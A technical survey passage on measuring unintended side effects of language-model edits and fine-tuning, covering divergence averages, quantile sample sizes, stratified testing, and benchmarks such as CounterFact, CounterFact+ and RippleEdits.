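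There is good evidence that some kinds of training change behaviour through a small number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and the trained model at every token of the trained model's replies to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 98 per cent of positions with one training recipe, SimpleRL, and at more than 83 per cent with another, DAPO, which restrains the model less. The average divergence was highest near the start of a reply and rose a little again towards the end.

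The team then tested whether those few positions mattered. They had the original model write the replies, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. The original model alone solved about 8 per cent of AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Taking 38 tokens per reply from the SimpleRL version, just under 4 per cent of the text, raised that to over 25 per cent, the trained model's own level. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's replies cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. Most of the tokens that lowered accuracy looked reasonable to a human reader.

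A low average over tokens can therefore hide a threefold change in what the model can do. However, reinforcement learning is a much broader intervention than an edit, and the pattern is not universal. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model produced denser changes throughout the reply. An average over tokens should be less misleading for edits of that sort.

The choice of divergence also affects how well an average reveals rare damage. *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which stops extreme values from dominating the statistics. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but a tester looking for rare damage wants extreme values to count. The KL divergence is unbounded, so a single terrible prediction can at least raise the mean.

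### From divergence to changed decisions

A mean divergence is easier to interpret if it can be tied to the model's behavior, such as choosing one answer over another. Usama and Qadir (2026) derive such a link in *Where Did the Update Go?* and test it on many models.

They consider a developer who wants to release an update that should affect only, say, medical questions, and who needs evidence that it affected nothing else. In their procedure, the developer declares in advance the region of inputs that the update should affect, called a declared change envelope, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the boundary after seeing the results. Every decision that changes outside the envelope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better. The test needs no correct answers because it only compares two models.

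Their main test set has 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and the decision is the option letter that the model prefers. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities before and after the update, and let g be the gap between the two most likely options before it. Suppose the update switches the decision from option i to option j. Option j was at best the runner-up, so p₀(i) exceeded p₀(j) by at least g. After the update, p₁(j) is at least as large as p₁(i). The probability that i lost and the probability that j gained must together cover the gap:

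$$\big(p_0(i)-p_1(i)\big)+\big(p_1(j)-p_0(j)\big)\ge g$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of all the absolute changes in probability, so it is at least g/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). Putting the two together gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)\;\ge\;2\left(\frac g2\right)^2=\frac{g^2}{2}$$

A decision can flip only where the divergence reaches g²/2. In the invented Final Cut Pro example, "Apple" had a probability of 0.8 and the next most likely token had 0.1, so g is 0.7 and a flip requires at least 0.245 nats. The edit moved the prediction by 0.237 nats, so the bound alone guarantees that "Apple" stayed on top. The bound is slightly cautious, since even a tie would have required at least 0.31 nats.

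With only the mean, much less follows. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large: the share of cases at or above a level t is at most the mean divided by t. Suppose the mean divergence is 0.01 nats and the model is confident everywhere, with gaps of 0.8. A flip then needs 0.32 nats, and

$$\frac{0.01}{0.32}\approx 0.031$$

Up to about 3 per cent of the prompts may have flipped, and the mean does not identify them. They could be scattered at random, or they could be every question about drug doses. An edit could come close to this limit. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, moving them to an even split produces a divergence of 0.37 nats. An edit could therefore bring 2.7 per cent of the prompts to an even split and leave the others untouched, and the mean would still be 0.01.

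By the same calculation, if every confident answer in a one-in-10,000 context flipped, the mean would rise by at least 0.32/10,000, or 0.000032 nats. Only a mean below that level would rule out such a change. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* limits the mean to 0.001 nats, which is about 30 times too high to rule it out.

### How well the mean predicts changed decisions

Usama and Qadir produced 256 variants of six models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, most by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and some with the knowledge editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Across all the variants, the mean KL divergence on questions outside the declared region had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. A simple curve fitted to the mean predicted leakage to within a factor of about 1.4. A tester can therefore usually use the mean to tell which of two updates disturbed the model more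 overall.

The prediction was less accurate for the good updates, with the correlation falling to 0.74 below 6 per cent leakage. Variants with mean divergences between 0.01 and 0.03 nats changed from 1.4 to 5.2 per cent of decisions. At equal mean divergence, two methods that learn from preferences or rewards changed about 0.6 times as many decisions as supervised training.

The g²/2 rule explains how equal means can give unequal numbers of flips. A divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt flips nothing if all the gaps are 0.8. The same mean could come from one nat on 2 per cent of the prompts, which is enough to flip all of those. It could also come from prompts where the top answers are nearly tied and almost any shift changes the answer. In the experiments, updates that adapted a model to medicine or law mostly flipped near-ties. They changed 50 to 60 per cent of the closest decisions but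 only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the most confident ones. An update that taught a rule for labelling news articles also flipped confident decisions.

With no extra work, a tester can get a better upper limit on the number of flips by counting the prompts whose divergence reaches their own g²/2. This count was at most 4.6 times the true number in all 256 variants, and among variants with less than 6 per cent leakage its rank correlation with leakage was 0.89. The limit calculated from only the mean and Markov's inequality was typically eight times too high, and for 53 variants it was 100 per cent or more and therefore uninformative.

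Net accuracy was a worse sign of change than either. The medical update raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, although 7.7 per cent of its answers there switched between right and wrong.

All these divergences are measured at the position where the model chooses a letter, on questions like those in the final test. Generic text did much worse when Usama and Qadir used it to prevent leakage. They added a KL penalty to the training and varied the prompts it applied to. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed outside the declared region. The news update was meant to make the model file science and technology stories under business.

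| KL penalty applied to | Qwen, medical | Qwen, news | Llama, medical | Llama, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 | 21.8 | 15.9 | 30.5 |
| Generic chat text | 8.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions from other datasets | 3.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions from the same pool as the test | 3.3 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The format of the prompts mattered, but their topic hardly did. The chat penalty averaged over replies of up to 64 tokens, while the other two applied only at the decision token, so dilution across tokens may explain some of the chat penalty's weakness. Still, keeping the divergence low on chat text during training did little to preserve multiple-choice decisions, and a low KL divergence measured on chat text is presumably weak evidence about those decisions too.

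### A context that an overall rate concealed

One experiment is a nearly textbook case of dilution. Usama and Qadir taught models 400 false facts, either by fine-tuning with the KL penalty from the last row of the table or with MEMIT. About 3.6 per cent of the test questions were neighbouring prompts. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed.

| Model and method | All questions outside the scope | Neighbouring prompts |
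|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning with penalty | 5.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, MEMIT | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama, fine-tuning with penalty | 7.3 | 90.3 |
| Llama, MEMIT with a higher preservation weight | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The two Llama edits have similar overall rates, with fine-tuning's slightly lower. A 10 per cent limit on the overall rate would accept both, even though one changed nine in ten of the neighbouring answers and the other about one in eight.

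The fine-tuned models had a KL penalty throughout training, but that penalty was also an average. Neighbouring prompts were only a few per cent of the questions behind it, so training could badly damage the model's behaviour on them while raising the penalty only slightly. When a developer uses the same average for training and testing, training favours putting the damage where the test will dilute it. Contexts can also be much rarer than 3.6 per cent. If a context made up one in 10,000 questions, flipping every decision in it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

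### Quantiles

An obvious remedy is to report percentiles as well as the mean. *KLOD* gives the mean, the median and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence per prompt for several knowledge-editing methods. Two of these methods, LocFT-BF and UltraEdit, have almost the same median, 2.32 and 2.39 nats, but their 99th percentiles are 5.6 and 7.6. *KLOD*'s own method has far lower divergence at every level, with a median of 0.06 and a 99th percentile of 0.51, so in that comparison the mean alone would have suggested the same conclusion.

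A quantile can also miss damage in rare contexts. The 99th percentile doesn't measure how bad the damage is in the worst 1 per cent of prompts, so damage in a one-in-10,000 context can be arbitrarily bad without changing it. To detect that damage, a tester would need a percentile above the 99.99th, which takes a very large sample to estimate.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, worked out how large. They were studying circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to reproduce the whole model's behaviour on one task, but the statistics are the same for edits. Take n independent prompts, sort the divergences, and use the m-th smallest as an upper limit for the true p-th quantile. This limit fails only if at least m of the n values lie below the true quantile, so it holds with probability

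$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\le m-1\big)$$

With 59 prompts, a tester can set an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, but that limit is the largest value in the sample. Using the sample's 96th percentile as the limit, which is nearer the target, takes 1,282 prompts. Limiting the 99th percentile with the sample's 99.5th takes 1,049, and limiting the 99.9th with a tighter margin and 99.9 per cent confidence takes 31,236. For the 99.99th percentile, even using the largest value in the sample as the limit takes 29,956 prompts, the same number needed for a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least once a context that occurs in one prompt in 10,000.

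These formulas require independent prompts, which are easy to overcount. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 altered inputs to get a million pairs, but they suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 samples because the pairs share inputs. Likewise, 1,000 passages of 300 tokens yield 300,000 divergences, one per token position, but they count as only 1,000 observations when estimating what happens in a rare kind of passage.

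### Maxima and limits on every prompt

The maximum is at least sensitive to a single bad prompt. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* reports it alongside the mean and median for several ways of choosing where in a model to steer. The test ran each method on 32 exam questions with eight random seeds, giving 256 measurements per method. When steering aimed to change answers to humanities questions, two methods had the same median of 0.050 nats, but one had a mean of 0.50 and a maximum of 15.6, while the other had a mean of 0.11 and a maximum of 1.0. The median hid this difference, though the mean showed it in this case because the damage was large and the sample included it.

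A maximum depends on one prompt and tends to grow with the size of the sample, so a maximum over 32 prompts is not comparable to one over 10,000. Any oddity in the data can also determine it. A maximum over Schwarzer and Niekum's prompts, for example, might have measured the effect of the truncated chat templates instead of the effect of the training.

Reading the worst prompts can reveal a context that nobody had thought of, and listing the ten worst requires no further measurements once the deviations are known. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the inputs on which a circuit for completing sentences about gifts deviated most from the full model, many of them involved a kiss or a necklace. For a circuit that predicts parameter names in computer code, seven of the ten worst cases shared the same altered input. The means, 5.2 and 3.9 nats, don't reveal either pattern.

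Evaluators can also extrapolate beyond the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each test query draws out an unwanted behaviour, fits the upper tail of those probabilities, and forecasts how the risk grows when a model answers far more queries than anyone could test. The forecasts depend on the test queries being representative of later ones. This is reasonable if the rare failures are extreme cases of variation already visible in the sample. It is much less reasonable if they come from a kind of input the sample lacks, because a curve fitted to cooking questions and coding problems contains no information about psychosis. The alternative is to search for failures deliberately.

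A stricter rule applies the limit to every prompt instead of to the mean. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* applies both rules, with a limit of 0.001 nats. For one method of steering refusals, the mean was below the limit in four of eight seeds, but all 32 prompts were below it in only two of those four.

If all 32 prompts pass, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 9 per cent of similar prompts would exceed the limit. Similar prompts here are exam questions in the humanities and sciences, which contain little that the model would refuse. The rule also discourages thorough testing, because each added prompt is another chance to fail. Allowing a small, stated share of prompts to exceed the limit would avoid this problem.

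### Separate contexts

Usama and Qadir conclude from the neighbouring-prompt result that each context that matters should have its own test and its own limit. The tester divides the inputs into contexts, which statisticians call strata, draws a fixed number of inputs from each, and reports a separate result for each. The tester can still calculate the ordinary mean by weighting each context's result by its real share of the inputs.

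Certifying an update takes a moderate number of prompts. Usama and Qadir use sequential tests, which let the tester check the results every few prompts and stop once the evidence is sufficient. If an update changes nothing outside its scope, their quicker test can certify a limit of 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence after 172 prompts. If it actually changes 1 per cent of decisions, the test typically needs 1,070 prompts, because 1 per cent is harder to distinguish from 2 than 0 is. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound instead is unsafe. In their simulations, a tester who recalculated such a bound every five prompts wrongly certified a third of the updates whose true rate was exactly at the limit being certified.

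Testing more contexts gives more chances for a false pass, so the tester has to divide the permitted error among the contexts. With ten contexts and a total error of 5 per cent, each context gets 0.5 per cent, and the tester needs about 530 prompts in a row without a failure, instead of 300, to show that a context's failure rate is below 1 per cent. Ten contexts then need about 5,300 prompts, which is less than a fifth of what random sampling needs for a good chance of drawing even one prompt from a context that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

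Noise is a harder problem. Changing the batch size of an unedited model, which only affects how the computer groups its calculations, altered between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of letter decisions in Usama and Qadir's six models. At a typical rate of 0.7 per cent, a sample of 300 prompts would show about two changed decisions without any edit. Two changes raise the upper limit on the rate from 1 per cent to 2.1 per cent, so a harmless edit could fail the test. Almost all of these changes occur in decisions that were nearly tied. When Usama and Qadir counted only decisions with a clear margin, the noise fell to 0.04 per cent for Qwen and 0.01 per cent for Llama. That is low enough for the test to work, but the test then leaves out close decisions.

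Free text is far noisier. Changing the batch size altered the substance of 11 per cent of Llama's replies to open-ended chat prompts and 21 per cent of Qwen's, as judged by a larger model, and no update could be certified even at 10 per cent. Coarse decisions are much less noisy. Whether the model refused an unsafe request, for example, changed in only 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of cases. To check a rare context in conversation, a tester should probably count a few well-defined outcomes, such as whether the model refused or recommended seeing a doctor, and first run the unedited model twice to measure the noise.

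The main limitation is that someone has to name the contexts. The neighbouring prompts were already a recognised group because researchers have used them for years, but damage in a context that nobody listed is averaged in with everything else.

### Weighting by cost

A developer often needs a single number in the end, for instance to choose between two edits. An ordinary mean weights each context by how often it occurs, which amounts to assuming that a bad answer costs the same everywhere. The developer can instead multiply each context's share e by a cost c:

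$$S_c=\frac{\sum_s e_s\,c_s\,K_s}{\sum_s e_s\,c_s}$$

Here K is the mean divergence in context s. In the example that opens this section, giving the rare context a weight of 1,000 and everything else a weight of 1 raises the score from 0.0105 to 0.46. The extra weight that Ong and colleagues gave borderline requests is a similar choice.

Testers have to use the weights when choosing which prompts to sample. A tester who draws 2,000 random prompts and applies the weight of 1,000 to the rare context afterwards will get a score of 0.01 about four times in five, because the sample contains nothing from that context. If the sample contains one prompt from it, the score rises to 1.7. Weighting afterwards multiplies the noise along with the signal. The tester can avoid this by first drawing a few hundred prompts from the rare context and then computing the weighted score.

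Severity weights, which set how serious damage is in each context, are a judgement, and people will disagree about them. Someone could also pick weights that make a favoured edit win. Publishing the result for each context next to the weighted score helps guard against this, since readers can then apply their own weights. Disagreement about the weights is not a good reason to use the plain mean, because treating damage as equally serious in every context is also a judgement, and it is hard to defend when the context is a message from someone in a manic episode.

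The frequency of inputs can also change. Usama and Qadir show that if a new use makes any input at most w times as common as it was in the test, the share of all inputs with an unintended change can grow by at most the same factor. Once w reaches 20, a limit of 5 per cent becomes 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out. If a company offered a general chatbot on a crisis line, where perhaps one message in ten showed signs of psychosis or mania, w would be about 1,000, and the developer would have to sample again from the new conversations.

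## Neighbouring prompts around an edited fact

In Usama and Qadir's experiment, fine-tuning did a lot of damage to the model's answers on neighbouring prompts. These prompts come in several kinds, and an edit can ruin the answers to one kind while barely changing the answers to another.

Take an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, an example that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, use. A tester could put any of these prompts to the edited model:

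| Kind of prompt | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject with the old answer | The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris |
| The same subject, another relation | The colour of the Eiffel Tower is | brown |
| A neighbour after a statement of the edit | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris |
| Similar wording, another question | The CN Tower is located in | Toronto |
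| Another context for the same word | The capital of France is | Paris |
| A fact that the edit implies | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | the United States |

Only the implied fact should get a new answer. For every other prompt in the table, a changed answer is damage.

### Other subjects with the old answer

The standard test comes from CounterFact, the dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues published with ROME. To build a neighbour, they looked up other subjects with the same relation and old answer as the edited fact, then wrote an incomplete sentence about one of them. For the tower, these subjects are other things in Paris. Such prompts are good at catching an edit that makes the model say everything in Paris is in New York. But as *SAKE* (2025) points out, CounterFact's specificity prompts only cover other subjects with the same relation and the same old answer.

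The usual score counts a neighbour as intact if the edited model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives a typical record, in which the edit changes the soprano Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London. One neighbouring prompt is "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of", with Vienna as the expected answer. Leibniz spent most of his career in Hanover, but a model passes if it ranks Vienna above London.

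Researchers still rely on this test. *MetaKE* (2026) defines specificity by the same comparison of two answers, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) measures locality on CounterFact's neighbouring prompts after 2,000 edits.

### A statement of the edit before the prompt

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found a gap in CounterFact by manually testing edited models. After they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the museum was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts". CounterFact's neighbouring prompts never mention the edited subject, so they cannot detect this side effect.

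The 2023 benchmark CounterFact+ puts a statement of the edit before each neighbouring prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. CounterFact tests whether the edited model still gives French as Montesquieu's native language. CounterFact+ runs the same test, but with a sentence before the prompt stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

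The table gives the percentage of neighbouring prompts on which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new one. Each edit changed a single fact.

| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared in the prompt. Edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. Relative to the unedited model, ROME lowered the score by 4 points on the older test and 30 on CounterFact+, while MEMIT lowered it by 1 or 2 points on the older test and 23 on CounterFact+. Smaller models did worse. With GPT-2-XL, ROME's score fell from 76 on the older test to 14 on CounterFact+,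 where the unedited model scored 52.

MEMIT was the most specific method on CounterFact, but plain fine-tuning was the most specific on CounterFact+. Fine-tuning is worse at carrying an edit over to rephrased prompts, so part of its advantage may be that it changes less overall.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted a score that responds to changes in any token. Their neighbourhood KL divergence averages KL(before‖after) at the next token over all neighbouring prompts. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, this score rose about fivefold for ROME on GPT-J and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

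The ratios are more trustworthy than the values. The published KL divergence for ROME on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, which cannot be right if the unit is nats per prompt. On the same prompts, ROME moved the average gap between the true answer's probability and the new answer's from 0.11 to −0.12. A shift of 0.23 requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.115, so by Pinsker's inequality the mean divergence must be at least 2 × 0.115², or 0.026 nats, which is over a thousand times the published value. The code may have averaged the terms for the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding them up, in which case the true figure is about 0.9 nats. These values are not comparable with KL divergences from other papers.

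### The same subject, another relation

Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 1,683 facts on newer and larger models, again making one edit at a time. They also added prompts about other properties of the edited subject. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model ranked the true answer above the edit's new answer.

| Model and editor | Other subject, old answer | Same subject, other relation | After a statement of the edit |
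|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82 | 80 | 62 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81 | 26 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 87 | 93 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 82 | 29 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 83 | 17 | 31 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, unedited | 81 | 84 | 58 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 73 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, MEMIT | 77 | 35 | 16 |

An edited model tends to favour "New York" when asked for the colour of the Eiffel Tower. This is a very basic failure, yet it barely shows up on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The largest of the three models was no less prone to it than the others.

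Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. After an edit, some parts of this mechanism give far too much weight to the last token of the edited subject. The more the attention had shifted, the more probable the wrong answer was. When they replaced the edited GPT-J's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the original model, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54 per cent in one of the two new tests and by 90 per cent in the other. This is good evidence that the shift in attention is a cause of the errors.

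They also tried to reduce these errors by penalising attention that shifts too far towards the subject during editing. With ROME on GPT-J, the penalty raised the score for other relations from 12 to 28 and the score after a statement of the edit from 30 to 49, though both remained well below the unedited model's scores. The score on CounterFact's own neighbours rose only from 80.3 to 80.9. A developer who tuned an editing method on that test alone would have had almost no reason to adopt the penalty, especially since it slightly weakened the edit on rephrased prompts.

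### Prompts that look alike

A prompt can also be close to an edit only in its wording. Rizwan and colleagues compared models' internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but has a different meaning. At every depth, including the late layers, the distractor was sometimes closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. An edit aimed at one sentence might therefore also affect others that are only worded similarly.

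To test this, they edited a model with AlphaEdit and wrote two versions of each unrelated question. One version used the edit's sentence with another subject, as in "The CN Tower is located in". The other covered the same fact in very different words, such as "Anyone who wants to go up the CN Tower has to travel to" (both examples invented). Since both versions concern the same fact, a difference in results should come from the wording.

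| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Total variation distance, top 20 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, top 20 | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ), top 20 | −0.016 | 0.030 |
| An edited answer among the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer among the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Similar wording made every measure slightly worse. But even with different wording, nearly half of the prompts got a new top answer, and the rank correlation was near zero, meaning that the order of the leading candidates after the edit was almost unrelated to the order before it. Most of the damage in this experiment evidently did not depend on wording.

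The edits' target answers rarely reached the top 20, so most of the new top answers were neither the old answer nor the target. CounterFact's score compares only those two. It would count many of these prompts as intact, because a model that has switched from "Toronto" to "Chicago" may still rank "Toronto" above the target, "New York".

Rizwan and colleagues recommend that testers of any such intervention, including activation steering and targeted fine-tuning, add control prompts that resemble the target in wording but request different information. These are easy to make, since a program can put new subjects into the edit's sentence. It also makes sense to write a version in different words, because without it the tester could not have seen that the damage in the table was mostly general.

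### Other contexts that need the same word

An edit that suppresses a word in one context may also suppress it elsewhere. Hakimi and colleagues studied this while trying to stop models from reciting passages. Their method, Output Vector Editing, changes what a few selected neurons contribute to the model's prediction. They compared versions limited to 5 or 20 such changes per passage with activation steering and with REVS, an earlier method that makes hundreds. The main test used 634 passages that OLMo-7B, an open model, recites from its training data.

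They measured side effects at three levels. First, for the same-target controls, they searched 30,011 other sentences for places where a suppressed token is the correct next token. They kept the places where the unedited model gave that token the highest probability, then counted how many of these predictions the edit broke. Second, they computed the KL divergence on 20 random contexts per passage. Third, they measured the loss on Wikipedia text and the scores on three benchmarks, including HellaSwag.

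The table shows the results when the model was restored after each edit. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 attempts at generating it came close to the original.

| Model and method | Passages still recoverable | Same-target predictions broken | KL on random contexts, nats | HellaSwag, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, up to 5 changes | 24% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-7B, up to 20 changes | 2% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | −0.4 |
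| OLMo-7B, REVS | 32% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-7B, steering | 28% | 7.8% | 0.068 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, up to 5 changes | 58% | 4.3% | 0.0024 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, up to 20 changes | 18% | 16.0% | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, REVS | 14% | 12.4% | 1.06 | −5.4 |

Of the three weight edits to OLMo-7B, REVS did the least damage and the 20-change version the most on every measure in the table. Loss on Wikipedia text also rose most with the 20-change version, but it rose slightly more with REVS than with the 5-change version. The measures differ greatly in how much damage they show. An edit that broke more than half of the model's confident predictions of certain words lowered its HellaSwag score by less than half a point, and the divergence on random contexts was about 0.002 nats. Few random contexts call for a suppressed word, so they again dilute the measured damage.

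In other cases, even the measures in the table rank the methods differently. On OLMo-7B, steering broke fewer than half as many same-target predictions as the 5-change version, but its divergence on random contexts was about 160 times larger. The steering acted on every token the model generated, so it slightly changed every prediction. On Llama 2, the 20-change version looks worse than REVS in the same-target test but far better on random contexts and HellaSwag. REVS's default settings are meant for a larger vocabulary than Llama 2 has, which explains some of its poor result, but adjusted settings still gave 0.69 nats.

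On OLMo-7B, the 5-change version did better than steering on the broad checks but worse on the same-target controls, so neither kind of check can replace the other.

Broad checks become more informative when edits accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits in a row to OLMo-7B, in three different orders. With the 5-change version, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose on average from 16.6 to about 18 after 50 edits and about 69 after 100. The final rise was 1.5 in one order and 108 in another. REVS, which had broken far fewer same-target predictions in OLMo-7B, raised perplexity by 2.1 after 100 edits. Same-target damage after one edit may predict wider damage after many, but a comparison of two methods on one model is weak evidence.

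### Facts that ought to change

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model should also place it in the United States. A model that still places it in France has not fully applied the edit, yet it would get a perfect score from any test that only checks whether other facts changed. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to separate them from damage.

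It covers facts within two steps of the edit in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Four of its six criteria concern answers that should change. For the tower, they would work as follows:

- Logical generalization: the tower's country becomes the United States.
- Composition with facts about the new answer: the mayor of the tower's city becomes the mayor of New York.
- Composition with facts about another subject: a restaurant inside the tower moves to New York with it.
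- Subject aliasing: "La dame de fer", a nickname for the tower, is in New York too.

The other two criteria concern answers that an edit should not change. Relation specificity covers unrelated properties of the same subject, such as the tower's colour. Preservation applies to questions with several right answers. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling.

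Cohen and colleagues wrote down by hand which relations depend on which, so that the facts could be sorted automatically. Changing a person's mother can change their siblings, aunts and uncles, so questions about those relatives don't count as unrelated. They tested only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model stated correctly before the edit.

On edits to well-known subjects, GPT-J edited with ROME made the right change in only 5.5 per cent of the logical-generalization questions, which test facts that should change with the edit. It kept the right answer in only 22 per cent of the relation-specificity questions, which test facts that should stay the same. Telling the model to imagine the new fact, without changing its weights, did better. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this kept 78 per cent of the unrelated facts intact, against 21 per cent for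 ROME.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, reran the benchmark on GPT-J with newer editors and reported the two kinds of change as separate rates:

| Editor | Implied changes made | Facts broken that should have stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
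| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit made more of the implied changes than ROME did, but it also broke more of the other facts. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did better on both counts. A neighbourhood KL divergence computed over all these questions together could not show these differences between editors, because it rises when an answer changes, whether or not it should have. The tester first has to separate the questions whose answers should change from those whose answers should stay the same.

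That sorting introduces its own errors. Huang and colleagues generated neighbourhoods for their editing method and marked each fact as one to change or keep. They audited 200 edits from each of three datasets and found an invalid or contradictory entry in about one neighbourhood in ten. Some questions have no right label, as Hase and colleagues argued with the example of a prime minister who leaves Downing Street.

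### Directions that nobody listed

A person had to think of each kind of prompt in this section. CounterFact was in use before anyone put a statement of the edit in front of its neighbouring prompts, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues name their reliance on manual inspection as the main limitation of their approach. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues point out that editing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark does not check this. There are too many distant facts, and there is no automatic way to tell which of them an edit should affect.

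Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to avoid the need to think up test prompts. A model first turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds random noise to the embeddings of the edited prompt's subject, its relation, or the whole sentence. It runs the model on the noisy embeddings before and after editing and measures how similar the two internal states are at the last token. This method needs no labels and can produce any number of test inputs.

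After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new score and CounterFact's neighbouring prompts gave mostly the same ranking of editing methods. The exception was AlphaEdit, which scored 77 to MEMIT's 70 on the CounterFact neighbours but was about level with it on EVK-Bench (83.3 to 83.7). This might mean that AlphaEdit protects the kind of prompt in CounterFact better than it protects the surrounding region.

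The change in internal state might also be part of the edit. The model may still treat an input made by adding a little noise to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" as a question about the Eiffel Tower, in which case "New York" is the right answer. EVK-Bench can't distinguish this kind of change from damage. It also tests unlisted directions only close to the edited prompt, so it would miss a change in the model's answer about the population of Poland, just as RippleEdits does.

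## Comparing with correct answers, the earlier model or a retrained model

An edit that changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower should not change its answer about the population of Poland. A tester can check this by comparing the edited model's answer with the correct one, about 37 million, or with the model's answer before the edit, which may be wrong. If the edit was meant to remove the influence of some training data, the tester could also use the answer of a model trained without that data.

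The first two baselines can give quite different verdicts on the same edited model (the wrong figures are invented):

| Before the edit | After the edit | Against the correct answer | Against the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 60 million | Wrong | Changed |
| 60 million | 60 million | Wrong | Unchanged |
| 60 million | 20 million | Wrong | Changed |
| 60 million | 37 million | Right | Changed |

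The first three rows look the same to a tester who checks only the correct answer, even though the edit had no effect in one of them. If the tester compares only with the earlier model, new errors can't be distinguished from accidental corrections.

### Both baselines in the editing literature

Researchers have used both baselines for years. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) measured "retain accuracy", the share of the original predictions that the edited model keeps, and "performance deterioration", the relative fall in task accuracy. They argued that keeping the original predictions is critical in production, where people may have tested them extensively. Such a developer would not want even a correction outside the edit's target, because nobody has tested the new behaviour.

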